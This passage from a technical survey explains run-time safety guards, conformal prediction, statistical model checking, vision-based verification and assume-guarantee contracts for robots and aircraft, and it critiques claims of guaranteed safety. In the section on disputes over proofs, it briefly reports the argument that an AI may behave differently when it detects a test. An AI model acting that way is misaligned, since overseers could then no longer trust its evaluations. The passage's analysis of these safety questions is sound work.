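These large improvements don't guarantee safety. Four collisions remained in the driving test, and up to nine with other shield settings. The shield has no verified backup controller, and if every option breaks the constraint, it executes the least bad one. It looks five steps ahead and, in the navigation tests, assumes that people keep walking at constant velocity. The mined constraint is also an imperfect stand-in for safety, because a robot could satisfy it and still hit somebody. In tests on recordings of a simulated agent and a person, the pavement limits flagged only 52% of the 1,696 contacts and raised a false alarm in 22% of the recordings without contact.

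In *EvoPlan*, a language model writes a PDDL plan, a validator checks it, and navigation software turns each action into waypoints. The robot executes the waypoints only if they satisfy the mined constraint; otherwise it requests a new plan. A wheeled robot carried out five missions, one run each, in a simulated factory with 9 to 15 people walking about. Four runs had no collisions, but in the other the robot collided when a dense group of people left it with no admissible new plan within the time allowed. In further simulations, there were no collisions when the factory held 10 people, but about 2.5 per run when it held 50. The waypoint check worked as designed, but the robot had no fallback manoeuvre for when planning failed.

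The team also ran the system on a real robot in an office. There, safety depended on a simpler monitor instead of the mined constraint. The monitor triggered replanning whenever a person came within 1 m. The robot then marked the person on its map and restarted its navigation, typically within 220 ms. The warehouse robot, moving at 2 m/s, would travel 0.44 m in that time. A complete new plan took about 18 s. In six complete runs the robot touched nobody, but the monitor recorded a minimum clearance of only 2.5 cm. These runs show that replanning works on hardware but do not test the mined constraint.

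### A symbolic supervisor for learned motion

In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) give their guard a certified backup. A person guides a robot arm through a motion several times, and software learns what velocity the tool should have at each position. The supervisor searches the finite model of the tool from *CSymPlan* for the winning set, the cells from which some policy can bring the tool to the goal without hitting an obstacle.

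At each decision, the supervisor predicts all the states the tool could pass through during the next command. If the cells containing those states are all in the winning set, it allows the command. If not, it looks up the certified commands for the current cell and picks the one closest to the learned motion. The arm returns to the learned path once it has passed the obstacle.

The safety proof holds for any learned motion, but like *CSymPlan*'s certificate, it assumes that the finite model is sound and that the arm's actual acceleration differs from the requested one by no more than the disturbance bound. The obstacle map must also be correct, and the safety margin must cover the size of the tool. For moving obstacles, the supervisor must keep finding new winning sets before the surroundings change too much. If it finds none, the arm may execute the learned controller's command without any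 certificate.

Kumar and colleagues also claim that the tool reaches the goal in finite time. But the check they describe only ensures that the goal stays reachable, so a learned motion that circled inside the winning set forever would pass every check.

They tested the supervisor in 300 simulated trials with handwriting motions, most of them with fixed obstacles, pushes or both. It completed 95.7% of the trials without a collision or a violation of its speed and acceleration limits. The 13 failures came mainly from running out of time or exceeding joint limits, which the model of the tool doesn't include. Another filter, based on barrier functions, completed 65.7% and collided in 18%. The researchers let this filter relax its safety inequality when it could find no solution, so the comparison doesn't show how a filter with a strict inequality would have performed.

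On a real Franka arm, the supervisor brought the tool back to its path after people pushed it and avoided a moving obstacle that existed only in software. The supervisor requested an update every 0.4 s, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would cover 20 cm in that time. The hardware runs were demonstrations, and there were too few of them to measure a failure rate.

### Safe sets that a network has learned

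Searching over cells becomes impractical when the search must cover all the joints of an arm, so Lunardi and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the safe set. For a given posture and direction of motion, the network returns the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything. A predictive controller uses this estimate to choose plans that the arm can always continue safely.

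The usual theory requires the set to be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some command keeps the arm inside. The learned set doesn't meet this requirement. For an arm with four moving joints, a solver found no such command for 0.91% of the 100,000 states tested near the set's edge.

Lunardi and colleagues prove that weaker conditions are enough. One of their controllers requires only that, for some fixed number of steps K no greater than the planning horizon, the arm can start anywhere in the set and return to it exactly K steps later. In between, it may leave the set as long as it breaks no constraint. If the set has this property and the model is exact, the controller always finds its next plan. The solver failed to confirm the property for 0.69% of the sampled states. It failed to confirm the paper's weakest condition, which is enough for a controller that solves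 many planning problems in parallel, for 0.02%. The learned set therefore comes much closer to meeting the weaker conditions, but nobody has shown that it meets any of them.

If the controller finds no new plan, it can abort the task. The arm then follows the last valid plan to a state in the learned safe set while the software computes a path from there to a standstill. The researchers prove that the arm then never breaks a constraint, provided that it can stop from every state in that set and that the computation finishes in time. To make the first assumption more plausible, they reduce the network's speed limits by a safety margin chosen by experiment. In the simulations, the computation met its 5 ms deadline in 99.76% of cases.

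In 400 simulated tasks, the controller with the receding constraint failed less than 2% of the time once the margin exceeded 30%. A simpler controller, which required every plan to end at a standstill, never failed. However, it reached its targets more slowly, and its tracking cost was more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18% for the controllers that used the learned set. The learned set therefore made the arm more efficient but allowed a few failures that the simpler controller avoided.

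The researchers also ran the controller on a six-joint arm that followed a box in a person's hand. The person led the arm towards obstacles, and it broke no constraint in the reported run. The controller planned from its own predictions instead of the arm's measured position, because friction in the joints interfered with feedback. About 8% of its cycles overran the 10 ms limit. The run shows that the method is practical on a real arm, but it did not meet the conditions of a correct state estimate or a timely switch.

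### When the guard has no good answer

A guard can only keep a machine in recoverable states. If the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 0.9 m in front of it, no command can prevent a collision. Full braking still reduces the impact speed to about 0.6 m/s, so the guard needs a rule for this case even though no proof covers it. To prevent the case from arising, the builder has to assume that people can appear anywhere outside the robot's view and limit the robot's speed so that it can stop in time.

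A guard that assumes very weak brakes and very fast pedestrians may stop the robot so often that its operators switch the guard off. Interventions can also disturb the learned controller. One of the navigation policies in *EvoPlan* has a memory of its recent actions. When the shield replaced "forward" with "stop", the policy continued as if it had moved and ended up in situations that were not in its training. The strict version of the shield lowered the policy's success rate by 4.3 percentage points. Using the policy's preference to choose between options of similar safety recovered most of this loss.

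Two guards can also conflict. Suppose the guard for the line permits only braking, while a second guard, which protects the robot from a forklift close behind, permits only holding its speed. No command satisfies both. If the builder connects the guards in series, the last one determines the command and the other's guarantee is lost. The builder needs a single set of recoverable states for both constraints, which would make the robot slow down before the forklift is too close.

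### Machines that cannot simply stop

A wheeled robot is usually safe standing still, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so its backup controller has to keep stepping until the robot is balanced. The learned sets of Lunardi and colleagues don't extend easily to walking robots. The method that generates their training data needs a motor for every direction in which the machine can move, and a walking robot has none that can push its body directly forwards. Its dynamics also change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

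Contact causes similar trouble for robot arms. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. Without bounds on these, a guard can't predict whether a cup will slip or how hard the arm will press on it. If the builder assumes very wide bounds, the guard may forbid every grasp. Choosing a backup action is also difficult, because an arm must release a trapped hand but keep hold of a heavy load. Without a good contact model, a builder can still limit speed and force, but this supports a narrower claim than "the robot never injures anyone".

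The best-documented guard in service is on aircraft, which can't stop in the air either. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot of an F-16 and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The pilot has the role of the unverified controller, and the pull-up is the backup manoeuvre. One requirement listed by Air Combat Command is that the system must activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Edwards AFB, where a test squadron proved the system, reports that a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration survived because Auto GCAS flew the manoeuvre.

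The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also states that the system can prevent an estimated 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies into the ground. The counts of saves leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. Still, the record shows that a guard can work for years on fast machines in regular service, at least where one hazard dominates and one manoeuvre deals with it.

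Civil aviation has a written practice for such guards. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, was published by the international standards body ASTM. It describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are too complex to verify or were not developed to aerospace standards. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), by engineers at Collins Aerospace, applies an earlier edition to learned components. ASTM requires the parts of the guard to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets, so the practice does not always reduce the work of assurance. The sensors, monitor and backup controller need correspondingly strong evidence if they guard against a failure that could destroy the aircraft.

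Auto GCAS also shows how guards can conflict. A pull-up that avoids a mountain could put the aircraft in the path of another. The Air Force has developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions, and Air Combat Command describes work to combine the two systems.

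## Using statistics where no worst-case bound exists

A run-time guard needs bounds on camera error and on how nearby people can move, but the builder may have no bound for the camera and only a very wide one for people.

An image of the pedestrian crossing depends on the light, the dirt on the lens and everything else in view, and no equation determines which images the crossing can produce. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, describes the lack of a known relation between the aircraft's state and its images as a central difficulty for verification. The paper calculates the images from the camera's geometry, but geometry alone cannot predict glare or a wet floor.

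Walking speed does limit where people can go. Suppose the robot needs 10 s to drive over the crossing with a fragile load. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can get 15 m in any direction. A robot that allows for every possibility has to wait until nobody is within about 15 m of its path, and in a busy warehouse that may never happen. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) discuss this "robot freezing problem" in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They instead measure how far off past predictions were and plan for errors of that size.

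### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. The split version uses some recordings to train a predictor and others to measure its errors. For the crossing, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on some of the recordings to predict where a pedestrian will be in 2 s.
2. Run the network on k other recordings, the calibration runs, and note the distance between the predicted and the actual position in each.
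3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the accepted miss rate and the brackets mean "round up". This error is the radius C.
4. On the robot, draw a circle of radius C around each new prediction and plan a path that keeps the required distance from the whole circle.

With 99 calibration runs and a miss rate of 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.6 m and the robot must stay 0.5 m away from people, its path has to stay 1.1 m away from the predicted position.

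The proof ranks the new run's error together with the calibration errors. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% probability of being among the smallest 95. The runs need only be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, so the guarantee holds even for a poor network, though the radius will be large.

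The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets and new runs the builder might have drawn, but the builder has only one calibration set. With 99 runs, about one set in 40 gives a radius that covers fewer than 90% of new pedestrians. To get a guarantee for the set at hand, the builder has to choose a somewhat larger error as the radius. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind. For 90% coverage with 1,000 runs and 95% confidence in the calibration set, its formula selects the 939th smallest error, while the ordinary rule selects the 901st.

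The guarantee also averages over people and places. Suppose nine out of ten pedestrians walk and one runs. A region that contains every walker and half the runners has 95% coverage, yet a runner has only a 50% chance of staying inside it. Similarly, recordings pooled from ten warehouses do not establish the coverage at any one of them.

### From one moment to a whole run

A circle predicting a pedestrian's position 2 s ahead covers only that moment, but the robot must avoid the pedestrian throughout the crossing. At one prediction every 0.1 s, 10 s of driving produces 100 circles. If each has 99% coverage, the miss rates add up to 100 × 1% = 100%, which gives no useful bound on the chance of at least one miss. This worst case is possible in principle, because every pedestrian could leave the circle exactly once, with a different 1% of them leaving at each step.

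Lindemann and colleagues solve this by dividing the accepted miss rate among the steps. For 95% coverage of the whole run, each of the 100 steps may have a miss rate of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. With k recorded runs, the radius at each step is then the error at place ⌈0.9995(k + 1)⌉ in the sorted list, which exists only if k is at least 1,999. With fewer runs, the formula gives an infinite radius. Even with exactly 1,999, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

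A builder can also calibrate on one number per run, the largest error at any of the 100 steps. The rank argument then applies to whole runs, so no division is necessary. A 95% guarantee now takes at least 19 runs, and a builder with 1,999 runs can use the 1,900th smallest error instead of the largest. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate this way. The disadvantage is that the radius is the same at every step, although predictions are usually much better one second ahead than ten.

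Predicting far ahead can still make the circles so large that the planner finds no path. Lindemann and colleagues therefore have the robot predict and plan again at every step, and prove that the one-step-ahead regions all hold simultaneously with the chosen probability. The planner must still find a path at each step, and if it cannot, the robot needs a fallback such as the verified stop of a run-time guard.

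### Testing the whole robot

Statistical model checking runs the complete closed loop many times under randomly drawn conditions and checks each run against the constraint, so it does not need a separate region for each prediction. If the true chance of a violation in a run were above ε, the chance of n runs in a row without a violation would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, that chance falls below 1% at n = 459, so after 459 runs without a violation, a builder can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate the constraint.

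*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this test into training. The program improves a neural network by trying random changes to its parameters, tests the result on randomly drawn scenarios, adds any failures to the training scenarios and repeats. It returns a controller only when a test finds no failure. The accepted controllers passed well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. A long test is prudent because each new candidate has another chance to pass by luck.

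The tasks come from Gymnasium and Safety Gymnasium, two collections of simulated control problems. In some, a legged robot must run without falling, and in others it must also obey a speed limit, although the reward favours speed. For every task, the researchers claim with 99% confidence that the controller breaks a constraint or misses its promised reward in at most 1% of scenarios. They also write that the humanoid does not fall from any initial state, but the certificate is consistent with falls from up to 1% of initial states.

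The test separates controllers that ordinary benchmark scores would not. Curcio and colleagues applied its safety part to 25 published controllers for four of the tasks, and 19 failed. But certified training takes a lot of computation. Training the humanoid's controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one core, while conventional methods take between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

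The certificate holds for the simulator and its distribution of starting states. Curcio and colleagues also certified controllers with about 1% random noise in the sensors and motors. This makes transfer to a real machine more plausible, but the noise is also simulated. They leave hardware tests to future work.

Tests on real robots avoid this problem, but they take too long when the required failure rate is very low. Suppose a robot fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, t must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives

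t = ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3,000,000 hours

One robot would need 342 years of testing. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would need about four months, provided the software stays the same and the robots encounter the full range of operating conditions. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Changing the controller restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change does not affect safety.

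### When conditions change after calibration

These methods all assume that the robot will meet the same distribution of conditions as in the recordings or simulator. A camera calibrated in summer may face a low winter sun, or a new shift schedule may bring more people to the crossing at once. The formulas will still return a radius and a percentage, but the true coverage may be far from that percentage.

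The robot can also cause such a shift by changing its own behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a faster route. Its model predicts the route is safe, but the training data didn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange points out that estimates of a model's error often assume fixed data, an assumption that fails as the robot changes its policy.

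People may also react to the robot. A builder might calibrate on pedestrians who meet a slow robot, get a small radius, and let the robot use it to plan a faster, closer path. Pedestrians then step back or hurry across, so their paths no longer resemble the recordings. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift. They recalibrate repeatedly as the robot adapts and give conditions under which the process settles. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not change how people move, which they consider approximately true of a cautiously driven car.

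Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly the assumption can fail. In their simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignores this reaction. When the radius was calibrated only once, to about 0.54 m, coverage fell to near zero against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after every change of plan also gave almost no coverage at first, because each radius came from pedestrians who had reacted to the previous plan. This pedestrian leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car, so lost coverage does not necessarily mean a collision. A pedestrian who tries to hurry across in front of the car could leave the region in a more dangerous direction.

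#### A margin for people's reactions

The researchers' own method adds a margin before the car uses a new plan:

new radius = calibrated radius + β × largest change in any command

The factor β limits how far a change in the car's commands can shift a pedestrian's path. If β allows a shift of 0.15 m for each 0.1 m/s change in the car's speed, and the new plan changes that speed by at most 0.2 m/s, a calibrated radius of 0.6 m becomes 0.9 m. The car starts with a very large radius and reduces it over several rounds of driving and recalibration. In the simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 m and coverage was at the target.

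To use this method, the builder needs a worst-case bound on how strongly people react, which is the kind of knowledge statistics was supposed to replace. The researchers suggest estimating β from data when no bound is available, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. The first radius must also be safe before any calibration.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and its radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. This is a weak test of the margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and no method produced a collision. The researchers also calibrated a 90% radius for each of the five drones and used the largest. The five 10% miss rates could add up to 50%, so this guarantees only 50% coverage for all five at once, although the measured coverage stayed above 90%. Calibrating on the largest error among the five, as Lindemann and colleagues suggest for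 groups of people, would directly guarantee 90% coverage for all five.

#### Adapting the radius while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the radius of the predicted region during operation. The software enlarges the next regions whenever a pedestrian leaves the predicted one, and slowly shrinks them while pedestrians stay inside. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this method to robot motion. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting regions to build shields while the robot plans.

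This method needs no model of how conditions change, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that its guarantee holds only as an average over time. With a miss rate of 5%, the pedestrian may be outside the predicted region at 50 of 1,000 steps, and all 50 may be consecutive. At ten steps per second, the robot would then drive for 5 s with wrong predictions, most likely just after conditions had changed. The software also detects that a region was too small only after the pedestrian has left it.

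#### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image or situation resembles the data used to establish the guarantee. If it doesn't, the robot can slow down or hand over to its backup controller. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study a related check for an aircraft that taxis by camera in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They extract rules from the aircraft's neural network to identify when its output is likely to be right. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it aborts or goes into a safe state.

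Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed the check. The researchers' model treats failures on repeated images as independent, which gives three in a row a probability of 0.6%. But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the aircraft may stop more often than the model predicts. Loosening the check would reduce stops but let more errors through. Some monitors have a guaranteed limit on missed failures. If the limit comes from conformal prediction, it assumes that future failures resemble recorded ones, so the monitor can miss a new kind of failure for the same reason the predictor can.

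### Steering an aircraft by camera

The network in that study is TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. It uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator.

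Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They sort positions and headings into a few classes and count how often the network confuses one with another. The network got the heading right for 67.5% of the images in one class and 51.6% in another. The researchers combine the table with simple models of the aircraft and controller. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates probabilities for finite random models, then computes the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers can also use the image counts to calculate a confidence interval for this probability. The calculation is no harder for a large network than for a small one, because the table is the only part of the model that represents the network.

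The result depends on the 11,108 images being representative and on conditions staying the same. The model also draws each error independently of the previous one, given the aircraft's true position and heading. If a low sun misleads the network for several seconds, the aircraft will keep steering the wrong way, and the model may greatly underestimate how often this happens.

Other studies looked for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the vision system caused the most trouble near the edges of the runway, and linked some failures to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a different view of each side. *SAVER* (2024) tested the system with random noise in every pixel, starting the aircraft 5 m off the centre line and letting it taxi for 100 m. Using 381 samples, it concluded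 that the aircraft could not get within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%.

#### Proofs that cover generated images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the table with a network that generates a runway image for any position and heading, with extra inputs that vary the image's appearance. A verifier can then analyze the closed loop for all the images the network can generate, without error rates. The guarantee is again worst-case, but it covers only those images.

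Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the extra inputs a physical meaning, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. These inputs may change in any way from step to step, so the proof also covers misleading lighting that persists. They show that their generator is more faithful to unseen images for the taxiing aircraft, which other researchers had already verified with generated images. They tested their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images.

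The analysis divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grey images, the best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in 3,464. Many of these collisions would happen regardless of the camera, because the car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s². By a rough calculation, even full braking would come too late from about 31% of the starting range.

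The grey-image analysis took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. With colour images, the researchers have decided just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and they estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600 hours. They also had to replace the part of the network that reads the distance. At full size, the original type had an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the replacement. But in ten hours the verifier could prove only 10 cells safe with the original type, compared with 120 with the replacement. A builder may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

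The complete result for grey images uses an older generator, whose images resemble unseen frames less closely than the new generator's do (0.45 versus 0.71 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical). Both generators were trained on a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to a real camera. Connecting them would require comparing the generator with a sample of real images, and the result would again be statistical.

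## Combining the parts and judging a claimed guarantee

The warehouse robot now has a checked plan, a controller with a tracking bound, a proved guard and a camera with measured errors. Each result depends on assumptions about the rest of the machine. Before the builder can claim anything about the whole robot, someone has to show, for each result, that the rest of the machine satisfies its assumptions. Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts for this.

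### Contracts between components

A contract states what the builder of a component promises about it, and the assumptions under which the promise holds. Let A be the set of all behaviours that meet the assumptions and G the set of all behaviours that keep the promise. A component whose possible behaviours form the set M satisfies its contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

If an assumption is false, the builder owes nothing. The robot's contracts could look like this:

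| Component | Assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The map is correct; "drive to the line" ends short of the line | The plan crosses the line only after the release, and the path leaves 0.1 m to spare beside the racks |
| Controller | The robot starts within 0.1 m of its path; the floor pushes it sideways by at most 0.05 m per time step | The robot stays within 0.1 m of its path |
| Camera | The light and the lens are as they were during calibration | The measured distance to the line is off by at most 0.05 m |
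| Guard | The distance is off by at most 0.05 m; the robot brakes at 2 m/s² or more; commands take effect within 0.1 s | The robot stays behind the line until its release |

Someone has to show that every assumption holds, which is called discharging it. Another component's guarantee can discharge some assumptions. The camera's guarantee covers the guard's assumption about distance, and the guard's guarantee covers the planner's assumption that the robot stops short of the line. Other assumptions need measurements, such as a brake test to confirm the 2 m/s² and a timing test to confirm the 0.1 s. The assumptions about the map and the lighting depend on the warehouse, so the builder has to inspect both or restrict the operating conditions.

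When engineers combine two contracts, the joint promise is G₁ ∩ G₂. The joint assumptions only have to be strong enough to imply A₁ and A₂ when both promises hold. For the camera and the guard, these assumptions are the calibrated light and lens, the braking rate and the command time. The distance error is no longer an assumption because the camera's promise covers it. Once engineers have combined all the contracts, the whole claim depends on the remaining assumptions.

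Contracts also determine when a builder can replace a part without redoing the analysis. The new part must work under all the old assumptions and meet the old guarantee or a stricter one. A retrained camera network fails this test if it needs daylight and the old one did not, even if its error is only 0.03 m.

Contracts need more care when they are circular, meaning that each assumes the other holds. Suppose the camera's images blur above 2 m/s, so its contract also assumes a speed below that, while the guard uses the camera's measurements to limit the speed. If the robot drives too fast with a blurred camera, neither builder has broken a contract, because each contract's assumption has failed. The engineers can rule this out by ordering the promises in time. They show that each measurement is accurate if the speed has stayed within its limit so far, and that the guard keeps the speed within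 its limit until the next measurement if all measurements so far have been accurate. A robot that starts from a standstill with an accurate measurement then satisfies both contracts at every step.

#### A camera that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the camera's bound of 0.05 m comes from conformal prediction and holds only 95% of the time. The guard's proof is valid only if the bound holds at every decision, so the two contracts are incompatible even though both contain the same number.

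The builder first has to find out whether the 95% refers to single images or to whole missions. If it refers to whole missions, at most 5% of them contain an error above 0.05 m. If it refers to single images, almost every approach could contain an image with an error that large.

One remedy is to give the guard a larger error bound. If the recordings support a bound of 0.3 m in 99.9% of missions, the distance the robot needs before it may accelerate when moving at 2 m/s rises from 1.36 to 1.61 m. The builder still has to include the remaining 0.1% of missions in the final claim. The builder could also install a light barrier in front of the line and stop relying on the camera there. Otherwise, the claim for the whole robot has to be probabilistic.

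### Adding up the failures

Suppose the robot must neither cross the line before its release nor hit a rack. The guard has a proof, the camera's bound fails in at most 5% of missions, and the tracking bound fails in at most 0.1%. A violation can happen only if at least one of the two bounds fails, so

P(violation) ≤ 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051

The builder can claim that at least 94.9% of missions are safe, but not that the robot is certain to be safe.

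This sum does not require the failures to be independent. If they are, the result is 0.95 × 0.999, or 94.905%, which is hardly any better. But several other conditions matter:

- Both percentages must refer to whole missions under the same operating conditions.
- The tracking figure must come from missions with realistic camera errors. Tests in which the controller received perfect positions do not count.
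- The proof must rule out a violation whenever both bounds hold. Any other assumption that can fail needs its own term, so if the brakes are too weak in up to 1% of missions, the claim drops to 93.9%.
- If the percentages are statistical, the doubts about them add up too. Two limits that each hold with 99% confidence hold together with at least 98% confidence.

The true rate of violations may be far below 5.1%, because a camera error 50 m from the line harms nobody. But at 100 missions a day, the claim allows about five violations a day, which nobody would accept at a pedestrian crossing. Eliminating tracking failures would lower the total by only 0.1 percentage points, so the builder should improve the distance measurement.

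A second sensor is one way to do this. Suppose a laser scanner also fails in 5% of missions, and the guard always uses the shorter of the two measured distances, so it brakes too late only if both sensors fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers may multiply the failure rates of redundant parts if the failures are independent. Both sensors would then fail in 0.25% of missions, raising the claim to 99.65%. But if thick dust blinds both sensors in 1% of missions, and their other failures are independent, both fail in about 1.2% of missions and the claim is only 98.7%.

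The same paper gives a formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This holds only if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε is only an overall rate for each step, the guaranteed probability is just 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, the two formulas almost agree for 100 steps, at 90.5% and 90%, but for 1,000 steps they give 37% and zero.

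### Six questions to ask of a published claim

A reader can judge most claims of guaranteed safety by answering six questions. The answers are more likely to be in the problem statement, the theorem's conditions and the limitations section than in the abstract.

1. **What is the constraint?** Find the exact definition of a violation and ask which accidents it leaves out. A certificate for the tool of a robot arm does not cover the elbow.
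2. **What is the model?** Check whether it includes speed, switches of mode and the motion between time steps, and whether the learned component is part of it.
3. **What is the disturbance bound?** Compare it with the operating conditions. A bound for dry floors does not help on a wet one.
4. **Which components have no proof?** Common ones are perception, the lower-level controller, the timing and the software that runs the guard.
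5. **What is the evidence for each assumption?** It may be another proof, a measurement, a data sheet or simply a number that the researchers chose.
6. **What happens outside the operating conditions?** Look for a check that detects the departure and a fallback that still works after it.

Dalrymple and colleagues define Guaranteed Safe AI as AI with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. Their definition is a good test case because it depends on the word "guarantee".

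The constraint is the specification, which should encode how much risk society accepts. A "guaranteed safe" system may therefore cause harm at a tolerated rate. The model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate these effects "if feasible". That qualifier weakens the definition, because without over-approximation the real system can behave in ways the proof doesn't cover. The definition sets no disturbance bound, since it describes a family of methods, but the paper says the world model should include its own uncertainty.

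The AI itself needs no proof if the verifier can check its output. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. The paper's approach relies on run-time monitoring outside the conditions in which the model applies.

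The definition also allows guarantees of very different strengths. The verifier may supply a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an estimate that approaches a correct bound as computing time increases. Suppose a program estimates after an hour that the robot crosses the line in at most 2% of missions. The true figure could still be 4%, because an asymptotic guarantee doesn't limit the error after an hour unless someone also knows how fast the estimate converges.

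Asking the fifth question also reveals a weak claim about testing in the same paper. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. But if the failure rate is constant, this test supports the claim with only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would require about three million miles without an intervention. They add that the result may stop holding if people start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles.

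### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is about AI in general, including systems far more capable than today's. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, especially if someone is looking for weaknesses or the AI behaves differently when it detects a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the use of models, although the theory made failures rare without proving that no bridge would fall.

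Some critics object that models of the physical world are too incomplete for strong proofs. We don't have a full set of rules for chemistry or biology, and even if we did, we couldn't measure the state of a human body precisely enough to predict what will happen to it. They conclude that a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of the world for a short time.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintains a widely used software-testing library, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer researchers to spend that effort on the threats themselves. He adds that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

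Dalrymple and colleagues' approach largely avoids the problem of size because the verifier, like a run-time guard, can check each output without analysing the network. They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

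#### Narrow machines

A model can leave out almost all physical detail and still be sound, as long as its bounds contain whatever the machine does. The warehouse robot's braking proof uses only a few numbers and does not model how the tires grip the concrete. It holds on any floor where the robot can brake at the assumed rate.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof replaces one problem with another. The builder now has to check whether the robot can brake at 2 m/s² on this floor, instead of whether a neural network will always stop it in time. This is much easier to check, because a brake test takes half a second, whereas testing the network would mean covering every situation it might meet. A proof is worth the effort if the assumptions it depends on are few, measurable and slow to change.

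#### Open environments

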